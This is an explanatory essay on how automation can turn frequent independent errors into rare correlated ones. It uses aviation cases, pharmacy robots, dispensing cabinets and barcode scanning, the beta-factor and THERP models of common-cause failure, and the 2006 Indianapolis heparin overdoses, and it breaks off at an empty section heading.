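# Automation and the Shift from Frequent Independent Errors to Rare Correlated Ones

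## What does it mean to trade frequent independent errors for rare correlated ones?

People who pay to automate a task usually expect fewer mistakes, since a machine does not tire, lose count or misread handwriting, and they often get them. But the mistakes that remain may happen together instead of independently. When nurses on a hundred wards count tablets by hand, each of them miscounts now and then, and a miscount on one ward is unrelated to a miscount on another. If one machine does all the counting, miscounts may almost disappear, but a fault can then put the wrong number of tablets into every packet.

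Safety researchers have long suspected that automation replaces frequent, small, unrelated errors with rare ones that share a cause and do much more harm. Artificial intelligence could cause the same shift on a larger scale, because a single model can do the work of thousands of drivers or doctors. Hospitals are a good place to test this suspicion, because they have used robots, scanners and computerised pumps for decades and researchers have counted the mistakes.

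### How a dose reaches a patient

A hospital dose goes through four main steps. A doctor orders it, usually on a computer, specifying the drug, the amount, the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and the times. A pharmacist checks the order against what the hospital knows about the patient, such as weight, allergies, kidney function and other medicines. The pharmacy then dispenses the drug, picking the right product in the right strength and getting it to the ward. Finally, a nurse gives it after confirming that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct.

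Someone can err at any of these steps, but every step after the order is also a chance to catch an earlier mistake. A pharmacist who sees an adult's dose on an infant's chart will call the doctor. A nurse's mistake at the bedside is harder to catch, because only the patient is left to notice it.

Four kinds of machine now work along this path. A pharmacy robot stores drugs in barcoded single-dose packets and picks the packets each patient's orders call for, a job technicians used to do by hand. A dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled cabinet on the ward that pharmacy staff stock and nurses open. With barcode medication administration (BCMA), the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label before giving a dose, and a computer compares both with the order. A smart pump delivers liquid medicine, usually into a vein, at a rate the nurse programs. It checks the programmed dose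 against its drug library, a list of limits the hospital loads onto its pumps.

*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) distinguishes the automation of control, where a machine does the task and a person monitors it, from the automation of monitoring, where a person does the task and a machine checks the person's work. The pharmacy robot automates control, the barcode scanner automates monitoring, and a smart pump does some of each. A faulty robot can produce errors that no person made, whereas a faulty scanner mostly lets through errors that people were already making.

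### Independent and correlated errors

Two errors are independent if their causes are separate, so that one occurring does not make the other more likely. Formally, A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For example, a nurse misreading a label one night gives no reason to expect that a technician will pick up the wrong vial the next day.

Correlated errors tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as a wrong entry, a software defect, or a bad update. The chance that two such errors both occur is greater than the product of their separate chances. If a technician fills a cabinet drawer with the wrong vials, the errors of the next six nurses who open it are correlated, however careful each nurse is.

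Human errors were never perfectly independent. Nurses all over a hospital will confuse two drugs that come in near-identical boxes, a staff shortage raises everybody's error rate at once, and a colleague who double-checks a calculation may repeat a mistake because she has just heard the answer. The difference in correlation between human and machine errors is therefore one of degree, and treating human errors as wholly independent exaggerates what automation has changed.

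Errors can also be correlated in two ways that are easy to confuse. They are correlated across cases when one shared fault harms many patients, users or vehicles. The badly filled drawer is an example, and its harm grows with the number of patients who receive doses from it before somebody notices.

Errors are correlated across checks when one shared fault gets a single case past several safety checks that were supposed to be separate. Suppose a medication order is wrong and the pharmacist misses it. The robot picks what the order specifies, and the bedside scanner finds that the packet matches the order. Both machines have worked correctly, and the nurse now has what look like two confirmations of the dose, although both rest on the same wrong entry. The victim may be one person, like the teenager at a San Francisco hospital who in 2013 swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of the one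 his doctor intended.

This trade matters because of how layered defences work. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) describes the defences against a pilot's mistake as a series of imperfect filters. It lists six for an airliner taking off: the responsible pilot's own vigilance, the other crew members, secondary cues such as odd sounds or vibrations, warning devices, people outside the cockpit, and machines that act on their own. Several imperfect filters can make a good barrier if they miss different errors, but if they all rely on the same information, together they are little better than one.

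Wiener reported that newer airliners of the time showed pilots a moving map, which quickly became their favourite instrument. When the flight computer had the aircraft's position wrong, the map shifted too, so a pilot who checked the computer against the map was only checking it against itself. Many of the pilots Wiener interviewed had a story about such a shift, and he thought they would be better off if the map disappeared when this happened.

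Two checks can fail together without sharing a fault. In August 1987 the crew of Northwest Flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The warning device that should have alerted them stayed silent, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators could not establish why the device failed. A single accident like this is not enough to tell whether the two failures had a common cause or merely coincided.

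### Three forms of shared fault

The simplest shared fault is a wrong input that a system copies to many cases. For example, a pharmacist types the wrong upper limit for a painkiller into the drug library, and the hospital's equipment, working properly, loads that limit onto all its pumps. The damage depends on how many patients need the drug before someone corrects the entry.

A defect can also be present in every copy of a machine but cause trouble only in particular circumstances. Wiener and Curry recount a 1979 case involving the Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft. It had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and automatically feathered the propeller (turned its blades edge-on to the wind), which was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered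 the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the plane came down in the Pacific and people died. Investigators found that such false activations were not unusual on that type of aircraft.

Faults of this sort are easy to misread because the accidents can happen months and miles apart, and each may look like a local mishap or the operator's mistake. How closely the accidents cluster depends on the trigger. A defect triggered by an unusual sequence of keystrokes may cause occasional injuries for years, while one triggered by a date may make every affected machine fail on the same morning.

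Finally, an outage affects every ward at once. If the server that holds the orders goes down, no nurse can scan a dose, and everybody notices. The outage may not directly cause any wrong doses, but it delays treatment and forces staff back onto paper methods they may hardly have practised. It also removes a check from every patient at the same time, so ordinary human slips are less likely to be caught.

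### Where the idea comes from

In their 1980 paper, Wiener and Curry argued against the hope that designers could "automate human error out of the system". They doubted that handing a function to a machine always makes the whole system safer. But they praised the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain, and credited it with a dramatic fall in such accidents after Congress required it in 1974.

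In one of their incidents, a crew entered a northern latitude into the inertial navigation system while the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. The system works out the aircraft's position by tracking its movements from a starting point, so that starting point must be correct. Neither the crew nor the system detected the mistake until after take-off, and because nobody could reset the system in flight, the aircraft had to turn back.

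The paper stops short of claiming that automation makes errors rarer and worse, a claim that developed over the following years. *Reflections on Human Error* states that the operator's altered role "may lead to fewer, but more critical errors", and Wiener wrote in his 1993 report that computer-controlled flight may "invite large blunders while eliminating the small errors" of manual systems. The version people quote is the shorter number 19 of Wiener's Laws, "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." Wiener left the first sixteen entries of this half-joking list blank. Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013) printed the list the month after his death, from a copy that his former student Asaf Degani had supplied. The journalist William Langewiesche, in a passage that the website Afflictor reposted, dates the list to the 1980s.

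Wiener's 1993 report suggests why digital devices behave this way. The flight computers of the time rejected entries in the wrong format but generally accepted absurd ones in the right format. Wiener once watched a captain in Atlanta prepare a Boeing 767 for a flight to Miami. The route included a waypoint (a named point on the map) near Tampa called TEPEE, but the captain typed TEEPE, a waypoint near Waco, Texas, and the computer accepted it. A pilot steering by hand may wander a degree or two off course, and the computer eliminates that error. But it also let two transposed letters put Texas into the flight plan, an error no pilot would make steering by hand. The crew caught the mistake at once because the map display showed the route swinging sharply west. Wiener pointed out that some aircraft had the same computer without the map, so their crews would have needed another check.

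The evidence for the rule was weaker than its fame suggests, as Wiener acknowledged. In 1991 he, Curry and several colleagues reported a simulator experiment with volunteer airline pilots, some flying the traditional DC-9-30 and others its much more automated descendant, the MD-88. Two independent analyses found no significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors. According to *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, the MD-88 crews did no better on any criterion, and the small differences favoured the older aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that automation makes errors in general more serious, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, which a simulated flight by each crew would be very unlikely to produce.

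Wiener's rule also doesn't establish the claim about correlation. It concerns the size of an error, and an error can be large within one aircraft, as when a flight plan leads to Texas, or because it reaches many people, as when a drug library misleads every pump in a hospital. Wiener's cockpit studies compared individual crews, so they could not measure the second kind, however long they ran. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener thought his findings probably applied to medicine too, but that was a conjecture.

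### The claim as a hypothesis

To be of any use, the claim has to be open to refutation. It divides into three parts:

1. Errors become fewer. After automation, the number of errors per dose (or per flight, or per mile driven) goes down.
2. Errors become more correlated. A larger share of the remaining errors comes from shared faults, so that they affect many cases or defeat several checks together.
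3. Errors become harder to detect. People take longer to notice the errors that remain, or miss more of them.

Any of these can be true without the others, but the trade requires the first two together, so errors must become both fewer and more correlated. If they only become fewer, automation is simply an improvement, and if they only become more correlated, the hospital is worse off. When both happen, the average error rate can fall while the risk of a tail failure, a rare event whose harm far exceeds that of an ordinary error, rises.

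The third part, the least obvious of the three, affects how long a shared fault does harm. One argument for it is that people have little reason to watch good equipment. Wiener (1985), in *Cockpit Automation*, thought that the equipment had become so dependable that pilots might not be able to monitor it effectively. Wiener and Curry had already suggested that moderate reliability could be the most dangerous, since it gives an impression of high reliability and leaves the operator unprepared for a failure. But some shared faults should be easier to find than scattered human errors. An outage is obvious, and forty identical overdoses in a week are more conspicuous than forty different mistakes. Machines also keep records, unlike people who miscount tablets.

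Those records also make it harder to tell whether ordinary errors have become less common. A hospital that installs scanners starts to log near-misses that nobody noticed before, so its error count may rise while its patients become safer. Rare faults are even harder to measure, because a study that watches nurses give a few thousand doses can show whether ordinary errors have declined but will probably miss a fault that occurs once in several million doses.

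## How can the average error rate fall while the risk of a disaster rises?

Suppose a hospital gives 1,000,000 doses a year, and the staff who pick them by hand get 0.015% wrong, each for a separate reason. That makes 150 wrong doses in an average year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is about 12, so a year with more than 200 errors should come less than once in ten thousand years.

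The hospital then installs a robot, and independent errors fall to 0.002% of doses, or 20 a year. Both error rates come from *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (Takase, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022), a study at a hospital in Kobe, Japan. The remaining figures are invented because nobody knows the true ones. Once every 50 years, on average, a shared fault in the robot spoils 5,000 doses before the staff stop it.

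| | By hand | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors per year | 150 | 20 |
| Shared fault (invented) | none | 5,000 errors, once in 50 years |
| Average errors per year | 150 | 120 |
| Standard deviation | about 12 | about 700 |
| Errors in an ordinary year | about 150 | about 20 |
| Errors in the worst year of 50 | about 180 | about 5,020 |

Spread over 50 years, the fault adds 100 errors a year, which brings the robot's average to 120, a fifth lower than the average by hand. But in 49 years out of 50 the hospital has only about 20 errors, and its managers see an improvement of 87%. In the remaining year it has more wrong doses than the old system produced in three decades. The standard deviation is so large because an ordinary year is 100 errors below the average and the bad year is 4,900 above it. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is therefore 0.98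 × 100² + 0.02 × 4,900², or 490,000, and its square root is 700.

"Once in 50 years" is also only an average. With a 2% chance of a fault each year, about 36% of hospitals would go 50 years without one, and about 26% would have two or more.

The robot is worse on average only if shared faults add more than the 130 ordinary errors it prevents each year. At 5,000 errors per fault, the break-even rate is about one fault every 38 years. If a fault came once in 30 years, the robot would average 187 errors a year and the hospital would have been safer without it, although managers would still see about 20 errors in nearly every year. They would have to wait many decades to tell whether faults come every 30 years or every 50.

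A larger fault has to be proportionately rarer, so one that spoiled 50,000 doses would have to occur less than once in about 385 years. A fault's size depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices it. The hospital gives about 2,700 doses a day, so a fault that affects every dose reaches 5,000 in less than two days, while one that affects one dose in a hundred takes six months. If the staff found a 5,000-dose fault in half the time, it would spoil half as many doses, and the hospital could tolerate it once in 19 years.

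### Why a tiny correlation has such a large effect

A standard formula gives the variance of the number of errors X among n doses, each of which goes wrong with probability p:

Var(X) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each dose contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, so n independent doses contribute np(1 − p). If the doses are correlated, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs also adds ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between two doses given in the same year. This correlation is 0 if the doses are independent and 1 if they always go right or wrong together.

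With the robot, n is 1,000,000 and p is 0.00012, so independent errors would have a variance of about 120. The actual variance, 490,000, is about 4,000 times larger. Solving for ρ gives about 0.004, a negligible correlation by most standards. If one dose went wrong, the chance that another dose picked at random from the same year also went wrong is about 0.4%, compared with 0.012% if nothing is known about the first. Comparing doses two at a time would almost certainly reveal no connection. But a million doses make about 500 billion pairs, and their tiny contributions to the variance add up.

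The average number of errors, np, does not depend on ρ, the correlation across cases. Correlation moves errors from many years into one year without adding any, so a hospital cannot judge the risk of a disaster from its average.

The factor n − 1 also means that the same correlation adds more risk in a larger group. One hundred such hospitals would average 12,000 errors a year between them. If each robot develops its own faults, about two hospitals have a bad year each year, and the national total has a standard deviation of about 7,000. If all the robots receive the same faulty update, decades can pass without a bad year, and then 502,000 doses go wrong in one year. The average is still 12,000, but the standard deviation is about 70,000.

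### When the spread matters

Whether a standard deviation of 700 is worse than one of 12 depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If each wrong dose does about the same damage regardless of what happens to other patients, total harm is proportional to the number of errors and only the mean matters. This is probably true of many ordinary errors, such as a missing vitamin tablet. On that assumption, the hospital should buy the robot, because refusing it for fear of the bad year would mean 1,500 more wrong doses over 50 years.

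The robot's advantage can disappear if harm grows slightly faster than the number of errors. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of errors in a year, so that twice as many errors do four times the damage. The average of X² equals the mean squared plus the variance. This is about 22,700 by hand and 504,000 with the robot, so the robot does about 22 times as much harm on average. Squaring is an extreme assumption, but the two systems do equal harm on average when doubling the errors multiplies the harm by about 2.1 instead of 2.

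The most obvious reason harm might grow like this is that a hospital can treat only so many victims. Suppose (another invented figure) that it can find and treat 300 victims of wrong doses a year, and that everyone it treats recovers. Under the manual system there are never more than 300 victims in a year, so everyone is treated. With the robot, 4,720 people go untreated in the bad year, an average of 94 a year across all years, even though the robot makes fewer errors in total. Timing matters as much as the number of victims. A fault that harms 14 patients a day for a year strains an intensive care unit much less than one that harms 5,000 over a weekend.

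Another reason is that some losses are irreversible, which undermines the averaging itself. The comparison of 6,000 errors with 7,500 is valid only if the hospital is still open in the 50th year. If a year with thousands of poisoned patients would close it for good, each year with the robot carries a 2% chance of closure, which accumulates to 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. Patients who would have depended on the hospital later would lose it too. Clustering makes no such difference to the victims themselves, since a death is equally final whether it happens alone or among hundreds.

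Clustering can be an advantage. After a shared fault, doctors have to work out what went wrong only once, and the same antidote or follow-up may suit everyone affected, whereas 5,000 unrelated mistakes would need 5,000 separate explanations. If that makes each extra case easier to deal with, clustering favours the robot.

Who bears the harm also matters. If the hospitals' faults are separate, a national insurer that covers all 100 can treat a bad year at two of them as a regular expense. But a faulty update installed at every hospital would give the insurer the same problem as the single hospital, a hundred times larger.

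### When checks fail together

Correlation across checks is different because it raises the average error rate. Suppose 10,000 of the hospital's orders contain a mistake each year, and each order goes through two checks before reaching the patient, each of which misses 1% of mistakes. If the checks are independent, both miss the same mistake 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time, and one wrong order a year gets through.

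Reliability engineers have a standard way to allow for a shared cause. The beta factor, which comes from the engineer Karl Fleming's work on nuclear reactors, is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. If each check misses a fraction q of mistakes and β is the beta factor, then

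P(both miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is the chance that the common cause defeats both checks, and the second is the chance that both miss for separate reasons. With q at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second only 0.008%. Together the checks miss about 0.11% of mistakes, so 11 wrong orders a year get through instead of one. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, makes the general point that a fairly small common-cause term can account for most of the joint failure probability when separate failures are rare.

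More careful checking would help little. If both checkers became so careful that they never made a separate mistake, the rate would fall only from 0.11% to 0.1%. A third check of the same kind would have about the same effect, whereas a third independent check would cut the misses a hundredfold.

A beta factor of 10% is fairly high for hardware. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, describe a checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508 that gives a beta factor between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers (the part of a safety system that decides whether to act) and between 1% and 10% for sensors. But even a beta factor of 1% doubles the joint miss rate, to 0.02%.

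Shared causes of failure matter more as the number of layers grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the techniques are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If 10% of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all ten (a beta factor of 10%), they fail together about once in a hundred. Almost all the apparent safety of the ten layers comes from assuming they are independent, so that assumption needs at least as much evidence as the layers themselves.

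The beta-factor model exaggerates this last result because, as Rausand points out, it assumes that a common cause defeats every component at once, never just some of them. Suppose instead that each pair among three checks has its own common cause and that nothing affects all three. Any two checks still miss together 0.11% of the time, but all three miss together only about 0.003% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* observes more generally that failure models with the same beta factor give the same results for every pair of components but differ in how failures spread through larger groups. A hospital could therefore know exactly how often two of its checks fail together and still not know how much a third would help.

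Rausand also criticises engineers' usual practice of holding the total failure rate fixed, which means that lowering β raises the rate of independent failures by as much as it cuts the rate of shared ones. In the model, a hospital that gave its second checker a separate source for the patient's weight would have fewer shared misses but more independent ones, which makes no sense. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warned in 2025 that uncertainties in its common-cause modelling could, in some cases, lead it to overestimate the potential for shared failures. The 0.11% is best read as an illustration of how much a modest shared cause can raise the risk.

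### Human errors were never independent either

One objection is that the comparison favors the old system by assuming that the robot has a shared fault and people do not. Look-alike labels, shared training and fatigue can lead many people into the same mistake. Takase and colleagues mention Norvasc, a blood-pressure drug, and Nolvadex, a breast cancer drug, as names similar enough to cause mix-ups. Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to the same cause. He advises engineers to find coupling factors by looking for similarities, and those he lists (the same procedures, maintenance staff and location) apply to a hospital ward as much as to a chemical plant.

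The objection is right, but for errors across cases it changes less than one might expect. Suppose that one year in ten a new look-alike packet leads staff to make 500 extra wrong picks, and that the other 100 errors a year remain independent. The average by hand is still 150 errors a year, and the standard deviation rises from 12 to about 150, which is still less than a quarter of the robot's 700. To match the robot, all of the human errors would have to come in a single burst of about 3,400 wrong doses every 23 years. Bursts that large are hard to produce by hand, because each person who picks a packet has a new chance to read the label properly, and one who does can warn the others.

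Correlated errors can also happen without a robot. If the pharmacy prints the wrong dose in a chart that every ward uses, careful nurses will follow it thousands of times. That misprint is the right error to compare with a fault in the robot's table. If the old hospital already faced such an error, of the same size and frequency as the robot's fault, and the robot replaced that risk instead of adding to it, the spread would be the same under both systems and the robot would be better. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much of the hospital's work already depended on one piece of information before the machine arrived.

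The objection is much stronger for checks, where people have a poor record. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have long used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from a 1983 handbook that has five levels of dependence between one person's task and the next. If the second task has a chance k of failing on its own, its chance of failing after the first has failed is a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence: 0 for independent tasks, 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. These levels can be compared with the beta factor by applying them to two checks that each miss 1% of errors.

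| Relation between the two checks | Both miss | Wrong orders that get through, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 1 |
| Beta factor of 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
| THERP, low dependence | 0.06% | 6 |
| Beta factor of 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| THERP, moderate dependence | 0.15% | 15 |
| THERP, high dependence | 0.5% | 50 |
| THERP, complete dependence | 1% | 100 |

These levels are little more than educated guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook assigned them without a documented basis and recommended that later researchers revise them. Engineers have instead used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from the mistakes of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each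 estimate rests on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed both actions. The actions were also successive steps by the same person, so the results are weak evidence about a colleague's check. They do suggest that 5% may be too low.

Evidence from hospitals is similar. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs independently. In practice the second check is often "primed", meaning the second nurse already knows the first one's answer. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, cites a study in which only about 1% of double-checks were fully independent, and primed checks brought no significant benefit. The review also describes junior nurses who hesitate to question a senior's preparation. Other nurses see little point in repeating the work. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain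 patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, one nurse says a dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is reasonable for most doses, but a second check done with this attitude will rarely catch an error that was already there on Wednesday.

Replacing the second nurse with a machine may therefore make the checks more independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that protection channels rely on different physical observables, technologies or signal paths, and a scanner that reads a barcode uses a different signal from a nurse who reads a name. The scanner will catch a packet of Nolvadex that two tired nurses mistake for Norvasc. But a wrong order still gets past both the nurse and the scanner unless the nurse questions it. The same two checks can be near the top of the table for drug mix-ups and at the bottom for wrong orders, so a hospital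 gains most from scanners if the mistakes that reach its bedsides are mainly mix-ups.

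## What do pharmacy robots and dispensing cabinets do to errors?

The worked example uses error rates from a 768-bed hospital in Kobe that introduced its robots in February 2021. Takase and colleagues compared six months of 2020, when pharmacists picked every drug by hand, with June to August 2021. Errors that a pharmacist caught before the drugs left the pharmacy fell from 324 in 158,548 orders (0.204%) to 50 in 114,111 (0.044%). Errors that ward staff or patients found later fell from 24 to 2.

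Most orders went through a robot that holds up to 1,200 packages. It moves the right bin to a hatch, a person takes out the number of packs shown on a screen, and a camera or a scale checks the amount. A second robot weighs and packs powders. For drugs that do not fit in the robot, or that need refrigeration or strict legal control, staff use a handheld scanner to compare the barcode with the prescription.

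The machines affected some kinds of error much more than others, as the errors caught in the pharmacy per 100,000 orders show.

| Kind of error | By hand | With the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 107 | 28 |
| Wrong strength | 52 | 0 |
| Wrong drug | 25 | 1 |
| Wrong form, such as a suppository for a tablet | 10 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 15 |
| All | 204 | 44 |

The remaining errors were largely human. Most of the wrong quantities happened with the handheld scanner, which leaves the counting to a person, and the "other" errors included putting medicine into a wrongly labelled bag. These look like separate slips by separate people. Over the three months compared, automation in Kobe removed errors without making the remaining ones noticeably more correlated.

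The study covers one hospital for short periods, without a comparison hospital, and both the patients and the pharmacists changed in between. The barcode scanners arrived together with the robots, so their effects can't be separated. Both before and after the change, a second pharmacist verified every filled prescription. That check caught 324 of the 348 known errors before the change (93%) and 50 of the 52 afterwards (96%), so errors leaving the pharmacy fell mainly because fewer errors reached the second pharmacist. Without the check, all 52 would have left the pharmacy, or 0.046% of orders, which is three times the rate the hospital had achieved with manual filling and the check.

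### Perfect machines in imperfect pharmacies

Other pharmacies have reported robots that make no errors. Beard and Smith (2013), in *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, describe a 1,000-bed English hospital that linked its robots directly to its prescribing computer in 2009. They found no errors from the combined system, which handled around 800,000 items a year. Errors in the pharmacy nevertheless rose for a while after the installation, because staff made mistakes with the items they were still picking from shelves, such as part-used packs and round tubs.

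An American study, *Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet* (Lin, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap between a robot's error rate and that of the whole pharmacy. A large hospital pharmacy first installed a carousel (motorised shelving) and then a new robot. The rate of errors caught before dispensing stayed at 0.5% with the carousel and fell to 0.41% with the robot, although the robot handled nearly 71% of the workload and its own error rate was 0%. If those figures refer to the same orders, the remaining 29% had an error rate of about 1.4%. The pharmacy already had an older robot, so the study compares two generations of automation, which may be another reason the overall rate fell so little.

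The largest of the newer studies, *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), covers 126.6 million medication orders over seven years at a 2,202-bed hospital in Taiwan. Dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of orders to 0.0038% after the hospital introduced dispensing cabinets. Barcode scanning brought the rate to 0.0035%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The rate then fell to 0.0014% with a smart counter, which lights up the right drawer and keeps the others locked. None of the 3,703 errors in the study harmed a patient.

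These rates come from staff reports, not direct observation of dispensing. The hospital's starting rate, almost all of it mistakes caught in time, is about a thirty-fifth of Kobe's. Taiwanese pharmacists are unlikely to have been that much more careful, so most small slips probably went unreported. That would not affect the trend if the share of unreported errors stayed constant, but the study does not show whether it did.

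Results for dispensing cabinets are more mixed. In *Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted 41 reported errors in a Korean emergency department in the six months before it began using a cabinet and 14 in the six months after. Errors involving drugs stored in the cabinet fell from 13 to 2, while those involving other drugs barely changed, from 11 to 10. Comparing the two groups is useful because the second period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and any general drop in reporting should have reduced both.

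Two reviews describe cabinets with smaller effects. *Prevalence and solving strategies of drug-related problems in adult psychiatric inpatients* reports that a pharmacist who observed medication rounds on a psychiatric ward saw errors fall from 8.9% to 7.2% of doses with a cabinet. The difference may be due to chance, and only harmless errors became rarer. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a French intensive care unit where errors fell from 20.4% to 13.5% of opportunities, compared with a fall from 19.3% to 18.6% in a comparison unit. Errors that caused harm did not decrease in the French unit either. Harmful errors are rare, so studies of this size could have missed an improvement, but they give no reason to assume that serious errors fall as much as errors overall.

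In some studies, the kinds of errors also changed. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 publications on cabinets. In one French comparison, wards with traditional drug stocks had nine errors caused by storage and wards with cabinets had none, but the wards with cabinets had more computer-related incidents. At an American hospital that added storage cassettes to its cabinets, records of controlled drugs became more accurate but dispensing errors increased.

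### How one mistake reaches many patients

A single mistake in filling a pharmacy robot or dispensing cabinet can cause many errors. Some machines, for example, count loose tablets into bottles from storage cells that each hold one drug. If a technician pours a stock bottle of 500 tablets into the wrong cell, the machine will count the tablets correctly but put the wrong drug into 16 prescriptions of 30 tablets each. To make the same errors by hand, the technician would have had to pick up the wrong bottle 16 times.

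Robots that pick single-dose packets have a related weakness. They need a barcode on every dose, so pharmacies often repackage drugs from bulk bottles themselves. If a pharmacy runs a bottle through the packaging machine under the wrong name, it produces hundreds of packets with the same false barcode. The robot will store and pick them as labelled, and the nurse's scanner will confirm them at the bedside. These errors are correlated across both cases and checks, and the last defence is a nurse or patient who notices that the tablet looks unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues list incorrect barcodes among the things that can defeat scanning.

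The English hospital guarded against filling errors by loading drugs into its robot only by barcode. That moves the risk to the table that links each drug in the prescribing computer to a product in the robot, a link Beard and Smith call crucial. A wrong link would send the same wrong product to every patient prescribed that drug, labelled with the right drug's name. Beard and Smith report no such case, but their paper shows why the table deserves as much care as the robot, since a single line of it can serve thousands of prescriptions.

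### Five nurses and one drawer

The best-known filling error happened at Methodist Hospital in Indianapolis in September 2006. Nurses in the newborn intensive care unit used heparin, a blood thinner, at 10 units per millilitre to keep infants' intravenous lines from clotting. A pharmacy technician with 25 years' experience loaded the unit's dispensing cabinet with vials of 10,000 units per millilitre instead. Five nurses then gave heparin from those vials to six premature infants, who received 1,000 times the intended strength, and three of the infants died.

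The vials were the same size, but the labels on the strong ones were dark blue instead of light blue and said "Heparin" instead of "Hep-Lock". They also gave the correct concentration. If each of the five nurses had independently had a 10% chance of missing all this, all five would have missed it once in 100,000 times.

A sensible safety rule had led all the nurses to skip the same check. After two infants at the hospital received heparin overdoses in 2001, the hospital allowed only the weak strength in children's areas. According to *Preemie deaths prompt special heparin caution* (2006), the nurses relied on that rule and drew up the drug without reading the labels. The rule had made the label redundant for five years, so when it failed, all the nurses were exposed to the same error at once.

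The cabinet did nothing to stop this. According to Fox News' *Indiana infant overdose reveals hospital error*, a nurse entered her own code and the patient's, a drawer of many different medicines opened, and she recorded how much she took. The computer controlled who opened the drawer and for whom, but could not detect which vial she removed. Albert Wu, a safety researcher at Johns Hopkins University, compared the nurses to people who trip because someone has rearranged the furniture in their home.

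Nurses seem particularly likely to choose a drug by its location. *Vial Mistakes Involving Heparin* (Vanderveen, 2009) cites a study in which nurses rated a container's expected location as the most important cue for selecting a drug, whereas anaesthetists relied most on its colour. Location is usually a good guide, but a single mistake in filling a drawer can mislead everyone who goes by location.

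In a simple model, each nurse who opens a wrongly filled drawer misses the mistake with probability p, and the first to notice it has the drawer emptied. The average number of wrong doses per drawer is then p/(1 − p). If p is 10%, the first nurse usually catches the mistake, and there is about one wrong dose for every nine wrongly filled drawers. If a shared assumption raises p to 90%, each wrongly filled drawer leads to nine wrong doses on average.

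Afterwards, the hospital removed the strong vials from its stock and brought forward its plans for barcode scanning. It also required a second person to read the label when someone loaded a cabinet, and two nurses to verify each dose for an infant. The loading check protects more patients for the same effort because it can catch the mistake before anyone opens the drawer.

### Heparin overdoses with and without a cabinet

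Despite the publicity, the error happened again in 2007, when two pharmacy technicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles delivered 100 vials of the strong heparin to the paediatric unit. Three infants, including the newborn twins of the actor Dennis Quaid, received heparin at 1,000 times the intended strength. According to *Drug safety lapses at Cedars-Sinai* (2008), California's health department found that neither the pharmacy technicians nor the nurses had checked the labels. The twins each received two overdoses over eight hours and survived.

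In July 2008, infants at Christus Spohn Hospital South in Corpus Christi, Texas, received heparin 100 times too strong. Relias Media's *Heparin overdose scare in 14 babies at Texas hospital* reported 14 infants affected, two of whom died, while the Los Angeles Times' *More heparin overdoses, this time in Texas* (2008) reported at least 17 affected. The hospital blamed a "mixing error" in its pharmacy, and its medical director said doctors had found no harm directly caused by the heparin.

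Corpus Christi had the most victims of the three. The reported cause was a mistake in preparing a single batch of the drug, and no robot or cabinet repeated the mistake. The Indianapolis technician's mistake could also have happened with an ordinary cupboard, and the nurses would probably have trusted the cupboard too. Machines add to the risk when they let one batch serve more patients, or when they replace people who would otherwise have handled and read the vials.

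### An overdose that passed every check

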